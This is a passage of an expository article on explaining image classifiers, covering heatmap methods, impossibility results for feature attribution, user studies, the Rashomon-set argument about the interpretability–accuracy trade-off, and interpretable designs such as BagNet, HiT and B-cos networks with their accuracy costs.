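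A more worrying result came from 42 crowd workers, who compared the two methods' maps for 250 image-class pairs without knowing which was which. For most classes, they usually judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger and more focused on the object. For sofas, workers picked Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. Someone choosing a method by how neatly its maps cover the object would therefore tend to choose the less faithful one. In examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM's maps made it look as if a model had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM's maps highlighted the lungs.

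### What the impossibility theorems prove

HiResCAM's numbers add up to the class score, apart from a constant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of property can be misleading as a sign of a trustworthy explanation. The paper studies methods that assign a number to each input feature (each pixel, for images) and that have two properties.

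One property is completeness. The numbers $\phi_j$ must add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its output for a baseline $x'$, such as a black image:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-f(x')$$

(Some methods average over many baselines.) The other property is linearity. If the model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's number must depend only on that feature's function. Two popular methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, have both properties. Integrated gradients accumulates gradients along a path from the baseline to the image. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players.

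A positive attribution does not always mean that increasing the input would raise the score, even in a model with only one input. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at $f(1)-f(0)$. Suppose one model is the straight line $f(x)=x$, and another rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.5 at $x=0.5$ and then falls steadily, passing through 1 at $x=1$. Both get an attribution of 1, but increasing the input slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. This happens because the attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, which is far from the input.

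The general theorem needs a baseline that lies partly outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. Under these conditions, one can pick any attribution for a feature and any behaviour near the input, and some model in the class will have both. So suppose a user wants to decide from the attributions whether a model has one local behaviour or another. Then

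$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of a correct answer for the least favourable model of each kind. A coin flip also reaches 1.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the models it describes. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem can't rule this out, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the methods to answer questions such as whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output. On images, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. But so were plain gradients and the two other methods they tried, which the theorem doesn't cover.

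The image experiment tested single pixels, whereas a radiologist cares about regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but this experiment did not test them. The theorem also does not directly apply to Grad-CAM on VGG-16, because Grad-CAM's values there don't add up to the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most methods are correct for linear models. HiResCAM avoids the theorem's limits only because it describes the model's last step, which is linear, while the layers before that step are far from linear.

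A more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), argues that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on the fact that models can fit the same data about equally well and still differ in which of two correlated features matters more. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the result may well be relevant to images, but the cases it analyses include tree ensembles and a form of linear regression. The result is also more of a problem for someone who wants to know which features matter in general than for someone explaining one fixed network.

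Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then querying the model many times to answer it. For instance, to find out whether an X-ray classifier uses a watermark, a researcher can alter the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. This test is simple and hard to argue with, but it requires someone to suspect the watermark first.

### Whether people can predict the model

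A heatmap might help raise that suspicion even if it is a poor guide to single pixels. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a model's output. The study recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh images. Only some participants saw heatmaps while studying, and nobody saw them during the tests, since a heatmap could give the answer away. One group got an uninformative map computed from the image alone, in case any extra picture made people pay more attention.

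The three tasks called for different kinds of understanding. In one, the researchers had trained the network on biased photographs, so it told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, the network distinguished two families of leaves that people can't separate by shape. The last used a standard ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the predictions participants saw were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. After screening, about 240 people remained for each task.

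Each score in the table is a group's accuracy at predicting the model's output, divided by the accuracy of people who saw no map. A score of 1 means the map did not help.

| Map shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers patches in turn) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
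| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM helped a lot with the huskies and wolves. In the final test, people who had studied its maps predicted the network's output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. The benefits were smaller on the leaves, where only plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did significantly better than no map. No method helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM had the lowest score on them, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

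More faithful heatmaps would probably not have improved the fox result. Grad-CAM already described the last step of ResNet-50 exactly, apart from the ReLU. Colin and colleagues also scored every method on a standard measure of faithfulness, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels and records how far the class score falls. This measure did not predict which methods helped people, and if anything, the methods it rated more faithful helped slightly less.

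They suspect that the foxes were hard because the network used similar parts of both animals. A map that highlights the ears doesn't show whether the network responds to their width or their colour. As evidence, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. With only three tasks, this explanation is plausible but not established. The participants were laypeople who spent five to eight minutes on the study, and a biologist who knows foxes might have learned more from the same maps.

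### Where the network looks and what it does there

Rudin had made the same complaint before this experiment. She shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The heatmaps look essentially the same, and although both mark the parts of the image the network is using, neither explains why those parts would be evidence of a flute. Rudin adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, which may make both the method and the network look better than they are.

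A single photograph can't establish how often maps for different classes look alike. Grad-CAM can produce different maps for a dog and a cat when both are in the picture. But the husky is the only prominent object in its photograph, so a map for the flute has little else to highlight. Rescaling the maps for display also hides how weak the evidence for a flute may be. Printing the class scores next to the maps would reveal any such weakness, but it wouldn't explain what the network detected in the fur.

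An explanation can be a true statement about part of a model. CAM, for example, lists exactly the contributions that ResNet-50 adds up in its last step, but the list can't replace the network, which has to run to produce it. "Altering the watermark did not change any of these predictions" may be another true statement that can't replace the model. Rudin's stronger claim is that explanations of a black box "must be wrong" because a perfect one would replace the original. This treats every explanation as an attempt to copy the whole model. Her argument shows only that a short explanation of a complicated model must be incomplete.

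Rudin writes that if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, a user who can't tell which cases are wrong can't rely on any of them. Grad-CAM on VGG-16 has roughly this problem, since nothing in a misleading map shows that it is misleading. Rudin also warns that a user who troubleshoots a black box with a separate explanation has to troubleshoot the explanation too.

A defender of heatmaps can reply that finding a fault doesn't require a complete explanation. The people who studied Grad-CAM's maps of huskies and wolves learned something true about a biased network from a few pictures. If the highlighted snow leads a developer to test the network on huskies without snow, that test will show whether the network relies on snow, so an occasional misleading map will waste some time but do little harm.

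This reply holds for faults that have a location and that a person would recognise as faults. It doesn't support the opposite inference, that a network is sound because its heatmaps look sensible, which is often the one that matters to a hospital deciding whether to trust a model. The fox experiment shows that a heatmap may reveal little even when it highlights the expected place.

### Explanations in words

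Some researchers now try to describe in words what a model responds to, which heatmaps don't show. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a post-hoc method that needs only a classifier's output probabilities, so an outsider could apply it to a commercial system. It begins with a prompt such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws the picture, the classifier returns a probability for the class under study, and two language-model agents use that probability to revise the prompt. The loop stops after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the classifier chooses the class ten times in a row. The output is a short list of words whose pictures raise the probability of the class.

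Heatmaps explain one photograph at a time, whereas UNBOX describes a whole class in words. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, UNBOX indicated that water, waves and marine animals often led the model to predict "snorkel", with little contribution from the snorkel itself. Carnemolla and colleagues still used a heatmap method, Grad-CAM, to see which parts of the generated pictures mattered.

UNBOX also tested whether the words it produces could help repair a model. In the training images of the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can learn to rely on the background. With a second model captioning the generated pictures, UNBOX produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. The researchers used such words to find training images that broke the pattern, then retrained the network to do better on its weakest group. Accuracy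 on that group rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% that the same training method achieves with the true group labels. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 91.0% because of the retraining, which favours the weakest group over the average, and not because of explaining the network.

It is harder to establish whether the words are faithful. Carnemolla and colleagues compared them with the official class names for 30 ImageNet classes, using a similarity score on which random words get 0.03. UNBOX scored 0.64 on ResNet-50 and 0.49 on a vision transformer. CLIP-Dissect, which has access to the weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 and 0.27 respectively. But as the researchers point out, if a network recognises snorkels by the water, a faithful description should differ from the class name. A low score could therefore indicate either a bad explanation or a biased model. The retraining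 result is better evidence, because useless words would be unlikely to pick out the right images.

Carnemolla and colleagues list human validation among their contributions, but the paper describes no experiment with people, so nobody knows whether the words would have helped with the foxes. The method is also slow. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a class that needs all 1,000 rounds takes roughly four hours.

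This method can describe only what the language model can name and the image generator can draw. It did badly on howler monkeys, which ImageNet photographs often show against dense foliage with subtle textures that are hard to put into words. For the same reason, it could miss a network's reliance on a meaningless texture in a lung.

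## Theoretical reasons to expect a cost, or none

Heatmaps and generated descriptions don't change a black-box model, so they can't lower its accuracy. An inherently interpretable model replaces the black box, and whether it must make more mistakes is partly a mathematical question.

### Interpretability as a restriction

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, do not define interpretability. They assume only that someone can divide the set $\mathcal{H}$ of models a developer might end up with into a subset $\mathcal{H}_I$ of interpretable models and the rest. The division may depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training data. Requiring interpretability then means choosing from $\mathcal{H}_I$ instead of $\mathcal{H}$. This is a simplification, since people disagree about which models are interpretable and many would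 say that it is a matter of degree, but it is enough to show when a cost can arise.

A post-hoc explanation method that works with any model doesn't restrict which model can be used, as Fazelpour (2024) notes in *Disciplining Deliberation*. But acting on the explanations can. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of accepting only networks whose highlighted image regions look sensible to a group of annotators. A hospital that applied this rule might end up with a less accurate network.

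Let $R(h)$ be the probability that model $h$ misclassifies a new image. Every model in $\mathcal{H}_I$ is also in $\mathcal{H}$, so

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R(h)\;\le\;\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}_I} R(h)$$

On the full population of images, the best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. The same is true of any restriction on which models are allowed, even one that serves no purpose.

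A developer sees only a sample of images, however, and picks the model $\hat h$ that does best on that sample. Its error on new images has two parts:

$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Approximation error is the error of the best model available, and estimation error is the extra error from failing to pick it. Restricting the choice to interpretable models can raise the approximation error but never lower it. The restriction often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the training images by luck.

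Here is an invented case, in which estimation error falls as one over the square root of the number of training images:

| | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, original data | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Interpretable, original data | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Unrestricted, 100 times the data | 2% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Interpretable, 100 times the data | 5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

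On the original data, the interpretable model is 2 points more accurate, even though the best model in its set is 3 points less accurate than the best model overall. With 100 times as many images, both estimation errors shrink to a tenth and the interpretable model is 2.5 points less accurate. The order reverses at about 2.8 times the original data, where both models have an error of 5.6%.

The square-root rule comes from a standard upper bound, and actual errors can fall faster. If the best available model makes almost no mistakes, the bound can shrink in proportion to the number of images, so 100 times the data cuts it to a hundredth. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that this can favour the black box. If the unrestricted set contains a nearly perfect model and the interpretable set doesn't, the unrestricted set's faster rate may outweigh the interpretable set's advantage of being smaller.

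Vision datasets tend to be large, so an interpretable model is less likely to be more accurate by overfitting less. On a dataset the size of ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs, any difference in approximation error should be easier to see. CUB-200 has only about 30 training photographs per species, so restricting the model is more likely to help there. Even on CUB-200, the advantage may be small if the backbone is pretrained, because it has already learned its features from many more images.

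How much data counts as "large" also depends on how flexible the models are. ResNet-50 has about 20 weights for every training photograph in ImageNet, and a bound based on the number of weights would guarantee nothing. Dziugaite and colleagues explain that the relevant flexibility is the models' flexibility on the kind of data they are given, which may be much lower than the number of weights suggests. Nobody has a simple way to measure this for a deep network, so the table shows how the gap can change with more data but can't be used to predict its size for a real network.

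### Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off

Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, meaning that it isn't necessary. She allows that some applications might need a complete black box, but says she hasn't encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk. Restricting the choice to interpretable models lowers the best achievable accuracy only if none of the most accurate models is interpretable. The inequality above allows for equal accuracy.

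Ties in accuracy do seem common on tabular data. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of model at predicting loan defaults from 23 features of a person's credit history. The data came from a competition whose organisers thought that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on this problem. An eight-layer neural network scored 72.2%, and the highest score, 73.8%, went to an interpretable model that adds up separate risk scores. Scores varied by about 2 points across test sets, so the 1.6-point difference is practically a tie. A decision tree that sorts applicants into seven groups also reached about 72%.

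The models reached these similar scores in different ways. Scrambling one feature, an external estimate of the applicant's risk, increased the prediction loss by 18% for one type of tree ensemble but by only 1% for the interpretable additive model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

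Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose training error is within a chosen tolerance $\theta$ of the best:

$$\{h\in\mathcal{H}:\hat L(h)\le \hat L(\hat h)+\theta\}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the error on the training data and $\hat h$ is the model that minimises it. If the best model gets 20% of the training examples wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 21% wrong.

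Rudin argues that because a dataset is finite, many different models fit it about equally well. If the set of good models is large and varied enough, it probably contains one that a person can follow. She offers this theory as a possible explanation for why researchers keep finding accurate interpretable models, but says such models may still be hard to find.

Semenova and colleagues first make the argument precise by treating the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. They admit this assumption is artificial. Interpretable models are not a random sample, and someone who expects a trade-off would say they are worse than average.

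Their second version drops the random sample and makes two assumptions instead. The first, closeness, is that for every model in the Rashomon set, some simple model gives outputs within a distance $\delta$ of that model's outputs. The second, smoothness, is that a small change in a model's outputs changes its loss by at most $K$ times as much, for some constant $K$. If we pack the Rashomon set with balls of radius $\delta$ that don't overlap, each ball contains a simple model by the closeness assumption. A larger Rashomon set fits more balls, so it guarantees more simple models that are also accurate.

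### From many good models to an interpretable one

This proof depends mainly on the closeness assumption. Semenova and colleagues show in a diagram that without it, the simple models can all lie in one region of $\mathcal{H}$ outside the Rashomon set. The conclusion then fails, because even a large set of accurate networks may contain only opaque ones.

If closeness and smoothness both hold, however, at least one fairly accurate simple model exists even without a large Rashomon set. Some simple model lies within $\delta$ of the best complex model, and its loss is at most $K\delta$ higher. A large Rashomon set adds more simple models to choose from.

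For tabular data, it is plausible that simple models closely approximate complex ones. Rudin and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that small decision trees approximate larger ones well, and that a single deeper tree can reproduce any ensemble of boosted trees. They recommend their approach "particularly for tabular data problems" with noisy outcomes. The evidence in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* also comes from simpler settings than vision, namely decision trees and polynomial models on 52 datasets from a public repository.

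Closeness is much harder to defend for models that work directly on pixels. One of the approximation theory results that Semenova and colleagues list is about approximating a function of $d$ inputs with one that is constant on each of $N$ pieces, such as a decision tree with $N$ leaves. The error bound shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many pieces. With 10 inputs, that is 1,024 times as many. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the multiplier has more than 45,000 digits.

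An accurate tree over pixels may not have to be enormous, because the guarantee covers a very broad class of functions and photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids. But the guarantee leaves no theoretical reason to expect a tree that anyone could read. Even a short rule about individual pixels would not explain much. Rudin herself says that sparsity, the use of only a few inputs, makes no sense as a standard of interpretability for pixels.

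Semenova and colleagues also suggest that similar performance across many different algorithms is an indirect sign of a large Rashomon set. By this test, vision looks different from credit scoring. Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major improvements in image recognition, so other kinds of algorithm don't match it there. But many deep networks perform about as well as each other, which suggests that the set of good networks is large, even if it contains few simple models.

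Networks with the same performance can differ in their internal mechanisms, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds constraints when training language models to favour interpretable mechanisms. This is a sensible way to look for an interpretable network, but variety alone doesn't guarantee that one exists, because networks can work differently inside and still be equally hard to follow.

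For small decision trees, a program called TreeFARMS lists every tree in the Rashomon set, and a user can browse the list for one that makes sense. Nobody can list all the good deep networks, so researchers sample them instead. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes ways to do this, such as training from different random starting points or perturbing the last layer. These methods mostly produce more networks of the same design, so they are a poor way to find out whether a more readable design would be as accurate.

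A good interpretable model can also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes/no conditions that must all hold. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no fast algorithm can reliably find such a rule, even when a perfect one exists. An algorithm can quickly find an equally accurate rule built from combinations of three conditions. But with 100 inputs there are 8 million combinations, and the resulting rule may be too long for anyone to read.

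Part of a measured accuracy gap may therefore come from the difficulty of training, so better training could narrow it without changing the restriction. Rudin says that networks that compare image parts with stored examples are harder to train than ordinary deep networks, though she reports that they had so far been about as accurate.

### Noisy labels and clean ones

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why simple models do so well on tables of data. Many outcomes people want to predict are partly random. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison may depend on whether they find a job, which is not in the data.

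Their explanation is that randomness in the labels makes a model's measured error more variable, which widens the gap between its performance on training data and on new data. An analyst who notices the gap switches to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction are close to the best. This makes it more likely that an even simpler model will perform well enough.

Semenova and colleagues proved parts of this for particular kinds of model and checked the rest by experiment. In one experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted the small decision trees in the Rashomon set. On average, the number of trees rose with noise. They say that the link between noise and the size of the set still rests mostly on experiments like this one.

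The same paper contains a result that makes the argument weaker for clean image datasets. It measures how much good models differ by the average share of examples on which their predictions disagree. For problems with two classes, this share is at most

$$2e(1-e)+2\theta,\qquad e=\hat L(\hat h)+\theta$$

With a tolerance of one percentage point, if the best model gets 28% of the training examples wrong, roughly as in the credit data, the good models can disagree on up to 43% of them. If the best model gets only 1% wrong, the limit is about 6%. When the labels are clean and a model can fit them well, the good models can't differ much in their predictions.

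Image labels are usually closer to noise-free. A sharp photograph of a bird contains most of what an expert needs to name the species, whereas a criminal record doesn't determine what a person will do next. Some noise remains, since some photographs are blurred and others contain several objects but carry a single label. Predictions from medical scans may be noisier, especially predictions of which patients will become ill later, so the argument from noise is probably more useful there than for bird photographs.

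Another difficulty is that deep networks can fit noisy labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, and it learned to match more than 95% of them. If a model can memorise its training data, noisy labels need not raise its training error much, so the formula would still give a low limit on disagreement.

None of this shows that an interpretable vision model must be less accurate. The formula counts differences in predictions, and two networks can give the same label to every image while computing it differently. So an interpretable network could in principle agree with the black box on every image. Clean labels only weaken one reason to expect that such a network exists.

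### Which forms of interpretability

Rudin's claim about vision is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. She writes that interpretability is much harder to define in vision and that "some forms of interpretability" can be built into a model without losing accuracy. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues go further and say that interpretable deep networks lose no accuracy even on the most challenging vision benchmarks. Only measurements of the accuracy gap can support this stronger claim, because nobody has shown that the closeness assumption holds for these networks.

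The phrase "some forms" is vague, and the cost depends on how interpretability is defined. A looser definition puts more models in $\mathcal{H}_I$, and adding models can never raise the approximation error. If every network counted as interpretable, the cost would be zero by definition. A stricter definition can create a cost. According to the 2021 survey, there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for very small models, but interpretability and sparsity are not the same thing.

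The opposing view is that the features that make deep networks accurate may have no short human description. A network might separate two species of sparrow by a combination of textures and edges that no birdwatcher has named. An interpretable model limited to features people can describe couldn't use that combination, and would be less accurate if no describable features separated the species as well. More training data wouldn't help, because the lost accuracy comes from approximation error.

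Rudin discusses a similar belief, that black boxes uncover "hidden patterns" people had not noticed. She answers that if a pattern is useful enough for a black box to exploit, an interpretable model might find it too, but she doesn't guarantee it. She adds that the researcher has to design a model flexible enough to fit the data that still finds patterns the user can interpret. Those two requirements could conflict when the pattern is a texture without a name.

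Her better reply is that each domain can have its own definition of interpretability. Experts explaining how they classified an image often point to parts of it and say why those parts matter. A model could likewise show that one bird's head resembles another's, without putting the resemblance into words. The model can then use features that have no name, so the sparrow example is no longer an objection to this form of interpretability. This leaves more work for the person looking at the two heads, who has to figure out whether the model matched their colour, their shape or something else.

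## Networks whose computation can be written out

A network can be interpretable without an explanation in words if its class score is an exact sum with one term for each part of the image. The terms then account for the whole score, so nothing has to be estimated afterwards. CAM already gives such a sum for ResNet-50, but each term depends on a large area of the image. Several groups have built networks whose sums extend back to the image itself, and their results show how this affects accuracy.

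### Adding up small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which ignore neighbouring positions. Each number in the last feature maps then depends on one small square of the image, which is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. They called the result a BagNet, after older "bag of features" programs that counted visual patterns without regard to their arrangement. A BagNet computes 2,048 features for every patch, applies the same linear classifier to each patch and averages the results:

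$$s_c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p} s_c(p)$$

Here $s_c(p)$ is the score of patch $p$ for class $c$, and $Z$ is the number of patches. The formula is the same as CAM's, except that $s_c(p)$ depends only on the pixels inside the patch.

BagNets reach 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with 17-pixel patches and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. (Brendel and Bethge plot the result for 9-pixel patches without stating the number.) ResNet-50, trained with the same software library's standard script, reaches about 93%, so the gap is about 5 points for the larger patches and 12 for the smaller ones. The comparison is nearly matched, but restricting the patch size also shrinks the network, because a 1 by 1 filter has a ninth of the weights of a 3 by 3 filter. Some of the accuracy loss may come from the smaller network. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 images per second against 570 for ResNet-50, because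 they reduce the resolution of their feature maps less. Brendel and Bethge suggest the design for cases where one would "trade a bit of accuracy for better interpretability".

A BagNet cannot represent how distant parts of an image relate to each other. In the BagNet paper's example, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle, because the network ignores whether a frame and a saddle are also present. It can learn that an eye sits above a beak if both fit inside one patch, but not the outline of the whole bird.

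Classifying ImageNet photographs depends surprisingly little on how the parts of the image are arranged. Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves local texture and destroys overall shape. People found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise, but VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper networks, including ResNet-50, combined distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 did. A 5-point gap on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about the gap on a task where the arrangement decides the label, such as detecting whether an organ is on the wrong side of the body.

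The patches with the highest scores for a class show what a BagNet uses to recognize it. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often show fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. For "book jacket" they show printed text, which explains why the network confuses T-shirts and websites with books. In one photograph, the network mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the top patches showed the green edges of sliced cucumber.

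People can learn more from this than from a heatmap on ResNet-50, since whatever the network detected must be inside a crop 33 pixels wide. The sum is also easy to simplify. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score with a one or a zero, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3–4 points at the best thresholds, so the network comes close to just counting the patches that favour each class. But the score of each patch still comes from a deep network that nobody can follow. People can't tell from the crop with the fingers whether the skin colour, the shape of the knuckles or the green background mattered most. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this, and define interpretability as how evidence from patches adds up to a decision.

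BagNet heatmaps were also surprisingly informative about other networks. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that a method ranked highest and recorded the probability that ResNet-50 still gave to its leading class. That probability averaged 0.49 when they chose the squares using integrated gradients computed on ResNet-50 itself, and 0.26 when they used a 17-pixel BagNet. Masking is an imperfect test and they did not include Grad-CAM, but the BagNet's exact heatmaps predicted ResNet-50's behaviour better than several methods that approximate how ResNet-50 works.

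### A transformer that keeps its patches apart

A vision transformer's output is harder to split into contributions from individual patches, because every layer mixes information between them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces the Hindered Transformer (HiT), in which patches never exchange information directly. Like many transformers, HiT has an extra vector, the classification token, from which the last layer computes the class scores. Only this token receives information from the patches, and the network adds each contribution to it without transforming the total afterwards. The final token is therefore a sum over patches and layers, and applying the classifier to each term gives each patch's contribution to the class scores.

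HiT's terms are less independent than a BagNet's. HiT weights the patches with attention, and the weights add up to one, so giving one patch more weight leaves less for the others. Changing one corner of the image can therefore change the terms for the rest.

The base-sized HiT reached 75.0% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. DeiT3-B, a black-box transformer whose training code and settings Jeanneret and colleagues largely followed, reaches 83.6%, and its predecessor DeiT-B reaches 81.1%. On CUB-200, HiT scored 79.0% and both black boxes scored 84.9%. On ImageNet, HiT therefore makes about 25 mistakes per 100 images, compared with about 16 for DeiT3-B. Jeanneret and colleagues describe the results in their abstract as a "reasonable trade-off in performance", but many users would not find them reasonable unless the explanations were very good.

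An experiment in the same paper points to the cause of the loss. HiT merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper by averaging them in 2 by 2 blocks. Replacing the averaging in a small version with a learned 3 by 3 convolution raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9% after the same number of training epochs (passes through the training images). The convolution mixes information between neighbours, so the terms no longer belong to separate patches. The convolution also adds weights, but a gain of 10 points is good evidence that keeping the patches separate lowers accuracy. Slow training may explain part of the gap, since doubling the epochs raised another version from 69.3% to 71.4%, and Jeanneret and colleagues suspect that HiT had not finished learning.

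The HiT paper also acknowledges that its maps show where the decision was made but not which features the network used there. Although HiT's map is an exact part of the prediction, it would probably help no more than Grad-CAM with the foxes.

### One linear map for each image

An exact sum over pixels is easier to get than these designs make it seem. ReLU either passes a number on or replaces it with zero, so for any one image, a network made of weighted sums and ReLUs gives the same result as a single weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The gradients are the weights of that sum, so "gradient times input", one of the methods in the fox experiment, writes out most of ResNet-50's prediction exactly. But the weights usually look like noise. The constant also can't be assigned to any pixel, because it comes from the network's biases, which are numbers that a layer adds whatever the image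 shows.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the network so that these weights would resemble something. An ordinary unit computes $w^Tx$, the weighted sum of its inputs $x$ with weights $w$. A B-cos unit computes

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^{T}x\,\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1, and the cosine is 1 when input and weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With $B=1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. With $B=2$, the usual choice, the output shrinks as the angle grows. Suppose $x=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $\hat w=(1,0)$. The cosine is 0.6, so the ordinary output of 3 becomes 1.8. The output can never exceed the length of the input, and it gets there only if the weights point exactly the same way as the input.

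Training raises the score of the correct class, and a unit can give a high output only when its weights align with its input. The weights therefore come to resemble patterns typical of the class.

Once the image is fixed, each cosine is just a number, so the unit above acts like a weighted sum with weights $(0.6, 0)$. Every layer is then a matrix $\tilde W_\ell$ that multiplies its input $a_\ell$, and a chain of matrices can be multiplied into one:

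$$f(x)=\tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x$$

For example, add a second unit with $\hat w=(0,1)$, which outputs 3.2, and feed both outputs into a final unit with $\hat w=(0.6,0.8)$. The final output is about 3.61. Multiplying the weights back through both layers gives 0.357 for the first input and 0.635 for the second. The inputs thus contribute 1.07 and 2.54, which add up to the output. Nothing is left over, because B-cos networks have no biases. (The transformer versions are an exception. They add a learned vector for each patch's position, and the sum over pixels omits what these vectors contribute.)

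The matrix $W(x)$ depends on the image, so the sum is a poor guide to what would happen if the image changed. In the unit with $\hat w=(1,0)$, the output is 1.8 and the second input's term in the sum is zero. Setting that input to zero raises the output to 3, because the input vector then points in the same direction as the weights. The second input was therefore reducing the output, an effect that doesn't appear in the sum even though the sum is exact. Bilodeau and colleagues raised a similar concern about attributions that add up correctly. In a BagNet, by contrast, altering a patch changes only the terms of the patches that overlap it.

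### What B-cos networks cost in accuracy

The first B-cos networks scored from 1.9 points below to 0.6 points above their standard counterparts on ImageNet. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to many more networks. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converted networks that others had already trained. The table gives top-1 accuracy for some of these networks.

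| Network | Standard | B-cos, trained from scratch | B-cosified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, 600 epochs | 80.9% | 79.5% | 77.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 600 epochs | 82.5% | 77.5% | – |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Vision transformer, base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| Vision transformer, large, with four convolutional layers in front | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

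With the short training schedule, the B-cos version of ResNet-50 is only 0.2 points less accurate than the conventional version. The gap grows to 1.4 points when both are trained for longer with more varied images. So far it is largest, at 5 points, for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose conventional version is also the most accurate of these. Böhle and colleagues point out that ConvNeXt's designers had carefully tuned its training procedure, and they expect B-cos networks to improve with similar effort, which is plausible.

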